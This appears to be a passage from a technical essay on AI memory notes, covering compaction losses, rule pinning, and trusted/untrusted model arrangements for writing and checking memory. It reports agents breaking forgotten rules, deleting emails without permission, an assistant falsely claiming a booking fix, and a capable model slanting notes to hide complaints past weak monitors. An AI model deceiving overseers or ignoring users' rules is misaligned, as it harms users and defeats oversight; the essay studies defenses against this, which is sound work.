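The measure is the reclaim rate, the share of cases in which the correction recovers the truth:

$$RR = \Pr\left[M(m, \delta) = y^* \mid \text{drift}\right].$$

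Here $M$ is the reader, $m$ the note, $\delta$ the correction and $y^*$ the right answer. "Drift" means that the model had committed to a wrong answer in the first session. The problems were 32 shopping totals and 32 logic puzzles on topics such as seating and ordering.

Kwon first produced the notes from a template, so the writer's ability could not affect the results. When the notes kept the total but left out the prices, the reclaim rate on the shopping problems was zero for both Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and xAI's Grok 4.3. When the notes kept the prices but left out the total, the rates were 0.99 and 1.00. Kwon also padded the first kind of note with neutral text to at least the length of the second, and the rate stayed at zero, so length does not explain the difference.

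As the argument about identical notes implies, the readers did not recover the correct total. With the stale total in its memory, Grok 4.3 repeated it in 57% of cases and declined to answer in the rest. With an empty memory it declined every time, so for that model a wrong conclusion without its evidence was worse than no memory.

Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer in both conditions, which is the safer behaviour. But when the software required a number and didn't let them decline, as a booking tool might, they gave the stale total in 72% to 100% of cases. When they had to guess from an empty memory, they never gave that number.

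The error also spreads when each note is written from the previous one. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight steps, passing only a short note from each step to the next, and planted one wrong subtotal at the start. When the notes kept just the total, about seven of the eight totals were wrong for both Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with none without the planted error.

### When a frontier model writes the notes

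To test whether a good writer would have kept the prices, which a template can't show, Kwon ran two existing memory systems on the same sessions, first with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama read the notes both times. One system, from the software framework LangChain, keeps a running summary in prose, and the other, Mem0, is the fact extractor that Peng also tested.

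| System and measure | Llama 3.1 8B writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain summary: reclaim rate, arithmetic | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| LangChain summary: reclaim rate, logic | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Mem0: reclaim rate, arithmetic | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Mem0: reclaim rate, logic | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Mem0: invented numbers per memory | 25.6 | 32.4 |

"Invented" here means that a number did not appear in the first session. Some of these numbers were correct calculations, but others were false, such as a made-up quantity of pens that would fit the wrong subtotal.

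The two systems give the writer different jobs. A running summary has to fit the whole session into one passage, and Sonnet kept the prices and quantities even though the prompt leaned towards conclusions. An extractor lists facts, and a stronger model lists more of them. Subtotals and recalculated totals count as facts, so the small reader has to pick the few figures that determine the answer out of dozens of others.

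That explanation fits the arithmetic but not the logic puzzles, where Mem0 did better with the stronger writer. A clue such as "Ana sits left of Ben" may survive extraction because it makes sense by itself, while a price is useless without its quantity, but Kwon doesn't test this.

The samples are also small. Each reclaim rate comes from 24 runs (eight problems, three times each). Mem0's drop on arithmetic, from six successes to three, could easily be chance. The summary's rise on arithmetic, from nine successes to 21, is the only change in the table that is clearly too big to be chance. It is safer to conclude that a stronger writer did not reliably repair extraction than that it makes extraction worse, as Kwon concludes. Peng, however, found that a much stronger writer improved Mem0's average score on ordinary questions. An operator who plans to fix this kind of loss by buying a better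 writer should test that writer in the memory system that will use it.

### Standing instructions

The Singapore traveller's rule about expensive rooms is a standing instruction, meant to hold for every later booking. Losing such an instruction is worse than losing an ordinary fact like the traveller's diet, which the reader can say it doesn't know. Nothing prompts the reader to notice that the price rule is missing, so it books the room without applying it.

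Zahn and Chana found that a model sometimes reports that information is missing after summarization and sometimes does not. In one test, a model compressed 2,000 drug measurements into a short summary. It could then answer 40% of questions about them, and for the other 60% it reported that it lacked the information. In another test, they placed 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the rules remained, falling to 62% after a second round and 46% after a third. This time the model gave no sign that anything was missing and used the usual choices instead.

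*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do once a rule is missing from their context. In each scenario, an agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It works through a long run of harmless tasks, the software compacts the session, and the agent then gets a request that would break the rule. Code checks the agent's action, so the count of violations doesn't depend on a judge model.

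None of the seven models broke the rule while they could see it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs on average. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

A judge model then checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those counts include runs in which Chen had added text to make the loss more likely, but when three judges rechecked 81 runs, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen edited the summary to put it back.

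Violations of rules particular to one organization, such as a limit on purchases above $100, rose the most, by 50 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6, because models tend to refuse such requests without any rule. A personal assistant's memory is full of rules particular to one user or organization. Safety training would not teach a model, for example, that this traveller wants to approve rooms above $200.

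These experiments concern compaction within a session, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% kept it and agents broke it in 28% of runs. A memory writer with more room should therefore lose fewer rules, but it still has to choose what to keep. Compaction affected rules that reached the agent as memory entries almost as much as rules that a user had stated in conversation.

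### Choosing a summarizer by its strength

Chen also had three models summarize for one another, which is a writer swap for standing instructions. Each figure is the percentage of 15 runs in which the agent broke an organization's rule:

| Summarizer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
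| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

When GLM wrote the summaries, the violation rate was 13% or lower with every agent. When GLM was the agent and worked from either of the other models' summaries, it broke the rule in more than half of its runs. GLM's good record therefore came from the summaries it wrote. Changing the summarizer made a larger difference than changing the agent, but Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent does not. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent.

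An operator choosing by reputation might well have picked Claude, whose summaries were far less safe than GLM's. General capability didn't predict safety in the main experiment either, where each model worked from its own summaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a light model, broke the rules in 4% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 30%, while the much larger Kimi K2.5 did so in 59%. Three summarizers and 15 runs per cell are too few to establish how capability and safety are related in general, but they are enough to show that an operator can't infer one from the other.

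Frontier models lose rules in long, realistic work too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran coding agents on tasks long enough to need repeated compaction. One task was to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing.

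Compacting earlier and more often barely changed the task scores of the models with the largest context windows, so the scores alone would not have revealed that rules were being lost. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

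The summarizer's instructions are a likely cause of these losses. Compaction prompts usually ask for progress, decisions and next steps. A rule from earlier in the chat is none of these, so a stronger model may follow the prompt and still leave the rule out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that the summarizers they tested kept only 17% of users' side instructions on average. A prompt written to preserve such instructions helped, but retention in long chats stayed below 40%.

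### Keeping the source

For lost evidence, the simplest repair is a different prompt. Kwon's source-first prompt tells the writer to keep every fact, quantity and unit needed to work the answer out again, and not to present the answer itself as established. The shopping session would then produce something like this:

> Buying 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. Wants the total before tax.

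Even a small model can write source-first notes. Kwon gave Llama 3.1 8B sessions of about 25 turns in which an amount of money depended on one dull detail, such as a rate or an exemption, and didn't tell it which detail mattered. GPT-4o-mini recovered the right amount from Llama's ordinary summaries at most 46% of the time, and never did once the summaries became very short. With Llama's source-first notes, it recovered the right amount 56% to 82% of the time.

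On the shopping problems, the prompt made up for most of the difference between a small writer and a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the total from Llama's source-first notes in 88% of cases, compared with 91% from LangChain summaries it had written itself and 100% from its own source-first notes. However, a small writer is more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across four versions with the same meaning, the recovery rate ranged from 38% to 78% for Llama, but only from 94% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8.

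Source-first notes have several limits:

- **They need room.** A note of 600 characters could hold 14 purchases but not 16. As soon as one purchase fell out, the reclaim rate dropped to zero with every reader.
- **They can fail silently.** Given an incomplete list, Opus 4.8 added up what was there and presented the result as the full total in all 96 runs. When the note also recorded how many of the original items it had kept, Opus pointed out the gap or declined in 94 of 96. Llama mostly ignored that line.
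- **They help only where the source is compact.** On the logic puzzles they did no better than a LangChain summary. Kwon did not test conclusions that rest on scattered evidence, such as whether a customer is generally satisfied.

Software can catch the second problem before a weak reader sees the note. It recalculates the answer from the note, compares it with the answer from the full session, and rejects the note if they differ. This check caught all 456 incomplete notes in Kwon's test, but it works only when code can do the calculation.

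The same approach might help with the transcripts in which the travel company's assistant falsely told customers that it had fixed a booking. A source-first note would replace the conclusion "Hotel problem solved" with a record that the assistant claimed to have rebooked the room and that no confirmation number appeared in the session. A later reader, or a person checking the notes, would then have a reason to doubt the claim. This is untested, and a writer inclined to favour the assistant could still fail to mention that the confirmation number was missing.

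### Keeping rules out of the summary

Standing instructions are short, so the software can store them separately and never ask a model to summarize them. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The software copies each rule into a protected list and adds the list, word for word, after every compaction. For an assistant with long-term memory, the software would load the list at the start of every session.

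In Chen's main experiment, pinning a rule of about 47 tokens reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It did not make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full conversation. The agents also followed a pinned rule when it was among 15 irrelevant ones.

Each of Chen's scenarios had one plainly worded rule. In ordinary conversation, a model has to recognize that a remark is a rule before pinning can protect it. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that looks only for such instructions and appends them to the summary. It kept more than 90% of the instructions in chats, tool use and long research tasks, and models then complied in 93% to 96% of cases. The extractor did much better than the general summarizers, probably because it had one narrow job.

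An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. When the user's next message repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13. It ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an agent running on a stronger model may do better. Operators should have the software itself require confirmation for actions that can't be undone.

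Pinning also preserves mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that strong models often turned permission for one task into general permission. If the extractor pins "book without confirmation" when the traveller meant one dinner, every later session will load the error. A pinned entry should therefore keep the user's own words and record what the rule applies to and when it ends. The list also needs protection from false updates. In Chen's tests, a message posing as a new policy from the operator led agents to break a pinned rule in 17% of runs. Adding a label to the rule stating that conversation could not override it reduced this only to 10%.

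Zahn and Chana store facts as well as rules in separate records, each filed under a subject and a property. Summaries never rewrite these records, so repeated compaction doesn't degrade them. Extracting 1,000 facts with Claude Haiku cost $0.36. However, lookup failed for 20% of questions with unusual wording. It is also a poor way to deliver rules, because a reader won't search for a rule it doesn't know exists. The software can look up facts when they are needed, but it should load standing instructions every time.

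### One summary per purpose

Some losses occur because one note has to serve several purposes. *Interpreting at Write Time* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a 15% discount granted during a negotiation. The discount reduces the profit margin, sets a precedent for later prices, suggests pressure from competitors, and may build trust. A short summary that records one of these meanings may lose the others.

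One study compared three ways of summarizing the same business relationship. A neutral summary recorded what happened without interpretation. A combined summary was meant to cover finance, risk, the relationship and competition in one text. The third method used a separate summary of every event for each of those four concerns, and the reader received all four together. Five models each wrote and read the summaries, and a judge model scored their answers from 1 to 5.

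The four separate summaries scored 3.97, the neutral summary 3.68 and the combined summary 3.34. The combined summary could be four times as long as the neutral one, but it came last with all five models, mainly because answers based on it were less accurate. Asking a writer to cover every purpose in a single summary may therefore be worse than giving it no purpose.

Separate summaries require four writes per event instead of one and produce four times as much text as a neutral summary. The extra text may account for much of their advantage. Once Sadowski and Chudziak adjusted for answer length, the lead over the neutral summary shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. Each of the four summaries scored below the neutral summary when read alone, so a system that loads only the summary it selects as relevant could lose the benefit. The evidence is also thin. The test used ten questions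 about two short series of events, which the researchers wrote so that the four concerns would diverge, and no human checked the judge.

For the travel company, a cautious version would be a neutral summary plus a short separate note on how well the assistant did its job. The traveller's complaint about the $240 room would then clearly belong in the note, and the writer would no longer have to weigh it against flight times and restaurants. But the company has to think of that purpose in advance, because separate summaries don't help with a concern that nobody listed.

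## Dividing the work between a trusted and an untrusted model

An operator who can run both models can split the work between them. The capable model is better at identifying what a session contains, and the trusted model is less likely to slant the notes on purpose. Whether a combination keeps both advantages depends on which model drafts the notes, which makes the final decision, and whose text enters memory.

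The same session can test every arrangement. On the July trip, the Singapore traveller complained about the $240 room and said that her employer would "probably" pay up to $250. Suppose that the first draft of the note, whichever model writes it, is this:

> Stayed in Singapore in July 2026, in a $240 room with strong air conditioning.  
> Liked the vegetarian restaurant the assistant suggested.  
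> Employer pays for hotels up to $250 a night.

The draft has two planted faults. It omits the complaint, and its last line is an unsupported entry because the "probably" has gone.

### The capable model drafts and the trusted model checks

1. The capable model reads the transcript and drafts the note.
2. Software splits the draft into single statements.
3. The trusted model compares each statement with the transcript and marks it as supported or unsupported.
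4. The software stores the supported statements and discards the rest.

The trusted model approves or rejects every entry, but the capable model writes all the text in the store. In the example, the trusted model should find the "probably" and reject the line about the employer. It approves the other two lines, which are true, and the complaint never comes up.

Small models are fairly good at this kind of checking. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a sentence, and described it as the state of the art for the task, with verdicts that correlate strongly with people's. Another check takes even less computing. It compares the probability a small model assigns to a sentence with and without the source in its context. According to *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*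 (2026), this takes about one forty-seventh of the computing that an LLM judge needs, works well on summaries, and suggests which passage supports each sentence. Judges and trained checkers that read the whole source were still more accurate.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) notes that many sentences in machine-written summaries are easily verified paraphrases, but it uses an "ambiguous" label for sentences whose verdict depends on how one reads them. "The room cost slightly more than her usual budget" is ambiguous in this way, because it is true if $200 was a budget and misleading if $200 was a limit she had set. A softened complaint can therefore pass a check that would catch an invented fact.

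### Why the checker misses the complaint

The trusted model needs one statement and one passage to check the line about the employer. It can notice that the complaint is missing only by going through the whole session, deciding what belongs in memory, and comparing the result with the draft. This is the memory writer's job, which the operator gave to the capable model because the trusted model was worse at it.

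Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, describe the problem with sets. Let $S^*$ be the entries that belong on a list and $\hat S$ the entries a model wrote. The two kinds of error are

$$\text{extra entries} = \hat S \setminus S^*, \qquad \text{omissions} = S^* \setminus \hat S.$$

A reviewer can see and question every extra entry, but can find omissions only by working out $S^*$ again.

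Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on short lists of words and a stated rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged one word at a time, their F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77. When they had to list all the words that fit, it rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The models also reviewed answer keys with planted errors, and detected extra entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting false alarms on correct keys left detection rates of 30 points for extra entries and 9 for missing ones.

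The models in those tests answered without reasoning first. Letting GPT-5.1 reason almost eliminated the gap on the word lists. But a simple rule defines the right answer for the word lists, unlike the question of what a traveller will want her assistant to remember.

Clinical notes are closer to an assistant's memory. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took notes on medical consultations, corrected them against the transcripts, and made flawed copies. They removed one fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in another 202. Across eight judge designs, the rate at which an LLM judge scored the flawed copy below the corrected note was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

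In real use, a judge has no perfect version of a note to compare it with. When judging single notes, none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Rewording the prompt, automatically optimising it and taking votes changed how often the judges raised an alarm, but did not make the alarms useful.

Larger models have this weakness too. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though those that reason at length often wrote reasoning three times as long as the document. They did worse when fewer passages were missing, so a note that lacks a single complaint is close to the worst case. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped a lot, but an operator could do that only after finding the omissions.

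Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy. The checker first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note, so it checks for specific facts rather than for omissions in general. A pipeline that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt describing the same procedure caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician on the team, working blind, agreed with the pipeline every time.

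Even so, the better method missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. For example, a note might refer to "the dispute over the room" without recording what had happened.

The trusted model could make such a list before it sees the capable model's draft, and the list might well include the complaint. But making the list also requires extracting facts, and models differ in how many they extract. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six older models listed the factual claims in news articles. GPT-4o averaged 22 claims per article, and the others averaged 14 to 16. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but the trusted model can't use its list to check the draft for a fact it left out.

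Models also differ in which details they rate as important. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two frontier models graded the importance of the same clinical details, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, though the models and the details were not all the same. The travel company could write a rubric that ranks complaints and spending rules highest, which would help a weak checker with the part of the job it does worst.

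A checker can also learn what matters from notes that people have written. *OmitEHR* (2026) used summaries from before language models were common to learn which sentences of a medical record clinicians tend to include. It flags sentences that look important but are missing from a new summary. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the price of having an LLM judge score every sentence.

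A travel company with years of handwritten customer notes could do the same, but it would also copy its staff's habits. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, and every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. They break down the discrepancies for only one of the collections, where 56% were missing facts.

### The trusted model drafts and the capable model points

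1. The trusted model reads the transcript and drafts the note.
2. The capable model reads the transcript and the draft. It may return only the numbers of messages that the draft seems to have missed, up to a fixed limit.
3. Software confirms that those messages exist and sends their original text to the trusted model.
4. The trusted model decides whether each message deserves an entry, and writes it.

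The trusted model has the last word and writes everything in the store. The capable model can only direct its attention. In the example, the capable model would probably point to the complaint, and the trusted model could then add this:

> Complained that the assistant booked a $240 room without asking.

The line about the employer may remain, because the capable model has no way to challenge an entry. The operator can address this by having a small model run the support check from the previous arrangement.

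The two arrangements differ most if the capable model prefers not to mention complaints. Let $D_C$ be the capable model's draft and $D_T$ the trusted model's draft. If the trusted model only checks, the store is $S_1$, and if it drafts and takes pointers, the store is $S_2$:

$$S_1 \subseteq D_C, \qquad S_2 \supseteq D_T.$$

Suppose a trusted writer records 60% of the important facts on its own. The capable model points to 70% of the rest, and the trusted model acts on 90% of the pointers. The store then contains

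$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.85$$

of the important facts. If the capable model never points to complaints, the store still contains 60% of them. A capable writer that never recorded complaints would leave none, and a checker that only deletes could not put them back. The rates here are invented, but the store always keeps at least what the trusted model noticed by itself.

That guarantee fails if new entries push old ones out of a short note. A capable model could then push out the complaint by pointing to ten messages about flight times, so its additions need their own space. The capable model could also point to a web page that contains an injected instruction. Limiting pointers to messages from the user and the assistant would block the most direct way to do this.

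The closest test of this division of labour concerns actions rather than memory. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang and colleagues took the tools away from a strong planner, gpt-6.1-terra, and gave them to a small trusted model, GLM-5.3-Flash. For every step, the planner submits a "contract" with a goal of up to 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits on what the step may touch. Code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. The trusted model then compares the goal with the user's messages and writes the command itself, leaving out anything the user didn't ask for.

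Wang and colleagues compared contracts with a trusted reviewer that could only approve or refuse the planner's own commands. In one test, they inserted an extra request into the planner's copy of the user's message. Neither method carried out the extra request, but contracts completed the user's real task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for the reviewer. The planner often put both requests into one command, so the reviewer had to refuse the whole command. Similarly, a checker that can only accept or reject a whole note will discard good entries along with bad ones.

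Contracts did not reduce unauthorized actions. On 96 ambiguous requests, after Wang and colleagues had clarified some confusing terms, contracts led to unauthorized changes in 29 runs, compared with 14 for the strong model working alone. One reason is that contracts led to more action overall. Among the runs in which something changed, the share with unauthorized changes was similar, at 45% with contracts and 40% for the strong model alone.

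All of those errors came from the planner choosing the wrong objects for a vague request, such as a user's old jobs within a range of ticket numbers. The trusted model couldn't see the system, so it couldn't check which jobs were the user's. Telling it to decline when unsure made no difference, because the precise goal and genuine quotation gave no sign of an error. Wang and colleagues cite a related study in which a monitor tried to distinguish an untrusted model's attacks from its honest work. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random piece of honest work, was 0.52 when it saw only the plan (chance is 0.5) and 0.96 when it saw the finished code.

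A trusted memory writer has an advantage here because it can read the transcript, which contains most of what it needs to check. It would lose that advantage if the capable model sent a description of its findings instead of message numbers. Contracts were also slow. The median run took 210 seconds, compared with 25 for the strong model alone, although much of that time came from passing many small steps back and forth. The study used a cooperative planner and measured benign mistakes about what a user had authorized, so it provides no evidence about a planner that tries to mislead the trusted model.

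### One model extracts and the other merges

Codex already has separate settings for the model that extracts notes and the model that merges them. An operator could divide the work like this:

1. The trusted model reads each session and takes notes on it.
2. The capable model reads those notes together with the old store. It removes duplicates, replaces outdated entries and writes the new store.

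The capable model writes the final text that goes into the store. If the operator swaps the two models, the trusted model writes the final text, but it works from notes that the capable model chose.

In the example, neither order repairs the draft. The merging model sees only the session notes, so it has no way to learn about the complaint and no "probably" to compare with the line about the employer. It may even make things worse. The store already has the instruction from May to ask before booking any room above $200, and a model that wants to reconcile the two entries could produce this:

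> Ask before booking any room above $250 a night.

The traveller never said this. The merging model would have turned a small error about her employer into a change to her standing instruction. Pinning the instruction outside the notes would prevent that.

Merging also allows a slant that a check on single sessions cannot catch. Suppose the traveller complains four times in a year and the trusted model records each complaint correctly. A capable model biased toward making the assistant look good could still merge these records into a note that she "sometimes has questions about prices". The note hides the pattern of repeated complaints, but no single session strongly contradicts it.

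An operator who mainly fears slant should therefore let the trusted model do the extraction and not treat the capable model's merge as final. The software can keep the session notes and link each merged entry to them, so that the trusted model can check the merge. It can also count entries by type before and after the merge. If there were four complaints before and none after, that would be a good reason to inspect the merge. Anthropic's dreams make this comparison easy because they leave the original store unchanged.

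If the operator mainly fears losing facts, it makes more sense to have the capable model extract them, since a fact missed in extraction never reaches the merge. But merging is also hard, because the model must notice when a new fact replaces an old one, and small models miss many such updates.

### Code checks the links and a person reviews the changes

1. Either model drafts, and every entry cites the messages it rests on.
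2. Code confirms that those messages exist and that any quoted words appear in them.
3. The software shows a person each added, changed or deleted entry beside the messages it cites.
4. The person approves, edits or rejects the change.

The person has the last word, and nothing reaches the store without approval.

SoMem, the memory system from *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, stores every new conversation as Source records, which no model can alter. The writer then organizes information from these conversations in Topic documents, which are ordinary text files grouped by subject. It dates each statement and links it to the Source records that support it. A small file called Core holds long-term preferences and standing requirements, and the software loads it for every question.

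The writer may freely regroup or rewrite the Topic documents and Core, but code checks each edit before it takes effect. It confirms that the Source records are unchanged, that every citation leads to a real record, and that dates and file paths are valid. If an edit fails a check, the old version stays. After a successful edit, the software builds a timeline, a map of links between topics and a list of recent entries, so the writer doesn't have to keep several versions of the same information consistent.

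These checks would accept the planted errors. The line about the employer could cite the message in which the traveller mentioned $250, and the citation would be valid. Omitting the complaint wouldn't break any links. According to the paper, its code can't guarantee that memory is correct or complete.

The links are useful because a reader can follow them. Without access to the Source records, the reader's accuracy on LoCoMo fell mainly on details. It dropped from 94.5% to 83.4% on questions about a single fact and from 88.2% to 78.5% on questions about time, but hardly changed on questions that combine several facts. The experiment used notes written for a system with links, and a writer making notes for a system without them might have recorded more detail. Removing Core didn't affect accuracy, but LoCoMo has no questions dedicated to standing instructions, so this doesn't show whether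 Core protects them.

The paper's full results for its three writers and four readers show how little the pairing mattered. The figures are the percentage of LoCoMo questions answered correctly:

| Writer | GPT-5.6 Luna reads | Gemini 3 Flash reads | DeepSeek V4 Flash reads | Qwen 3.8 Flash reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 91.2 |
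| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

Readers did not need notes in their own style. Of the three models that both wrote and read notes, only Luna scored highest with its own. In a system like this, then, having a different light model write the notes reduces the reader's accuracy very little.

Building the memory and answering the LoCoMo questions with SoMem cost about $230 at list prices, compared with less than $7 with Mem0. Discounts for repeated text would reduce SoMem's cost to $96.

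It has one optional feature aimed at omissions. After an update, the software asks a factual question about the new conversation, and if the question can't be answered from the memory, the writer repairs the memory. This would catch the missing complaint only if the question was about complaints. A capable writer that also chose the questions could avoid the subject, so the questions should come from the trusted model or a fixed list.

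A person reviewing the example would see the line about the employer beside the words "probably pay up to $250" and could correct it. The complaint would not appear in the list of changes, because no entry mentions it. The software could also list the user's messages that no entry cites. That list would include the complaint, but perhaps among forty messages about flights, so the trusted model might have to rank them. Listing uncited messages would give the reviewer something visible to check, much as the placeholders in *AbsenceBench* did, but it is untested for memory.

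There is little evidence on how well people review machine-written notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes with planted errors and caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. People may therefore not share the weakness of LLM judges, though both rates may have been low. Physicians also know what a consultation should cover, whereas an employee reading a stranger's travel notes knows much less about what they should include. The traveller herself may be the best person to notice that her complaint is missing.

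People don't always agree on quality either. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters score each of more than 5,000 model answers. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.28 and reached 0.47 for completeness.

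### Who should review whose notes

A model checking a note may be lenient for reasons unrelated to the note's quality. It may favour its own output (self-preference) or that of related models (family bias). It may also judge the same text more leniently when the conversation presents that text as the model's own (self-attribution bias).

A support check is a series of yes-or-no questions, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested self-preference in that format. Let $O(J,G)$ be the rate at which judge $J$ passes output from model $G$ on criteria that the output really fails. They compared a judge's leniency towards itself with its average leniency towards unrelated models:

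$$R = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{mean of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated } G}.$$

A value of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, which can be checked by running the code, $R$ was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, so its ratio compares two fairly small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from about 1 to 1.5, and only two of the twelve were statistically significant.

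When scoring medical advice, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The two larger Gemma judges gave the 4B model 3 to 4 extra points. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other. A panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but did not remove it.

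Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to separate bias from real quality. In simplified form, they modelled a judge's score as

$$\tilde S = c + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the human rating, $c$ and $\beta$ describe how the judge uses the scale, and each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. So $\gamma$ is self-preference and $\lambda$ is family bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured their families. The effects were small. A gap of 0.02 between two models was comparable to the self-preference, though most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, so even that could change a ranking. For most models the bias was lower on summaries than on open questions.

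Some of what researchers have measured may not be self-preference at all. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge which got a question wrong probably can't recognise the right answer either. It may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it is guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured

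$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R).$$

Here $s_J(a,b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for $a$ over $b$, $o_J$ is $J$'s own inferior answer, $o_K$ is the other model's, and $o_R$ is the better answer. Only a positive $\Delta$ counts as self-preference.

This control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had found, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. None remained on news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than another model's. However, those two models are old, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

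The result gives less reason to expect strong self-preference when a model checks notes, but it conflicts less with Pombal and colleagues' findings than it may seem to. Their ratio also compares how a judge treats its own outputs with how it treats those of other models, although not on the same failures. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 at three of four difficulty levels and fell to zero at the easiest. A reasonable reading is that self-preference is real for some models and tasks, often smaller than early studies suggested, and unmeasured for memory notes. Choosing a checker from another family has little downside, so an operator can do it without first knowing how large the effect is. Family bias is also a reason not to use a smaller model from the assistant's own family as its checker.

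The strength of self-attribution bias depends on how a model's work is presented back to it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write code patches and then rate them. When the patch appeared in a fresh conversation as text from the user, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single answer. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch written to follow an injected instruction.

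The bias appeared when the text was in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the text made little difference, and letting it reason more did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's patches in the same format, so an operator who tests a checker on notes written by another model could miss the problem.

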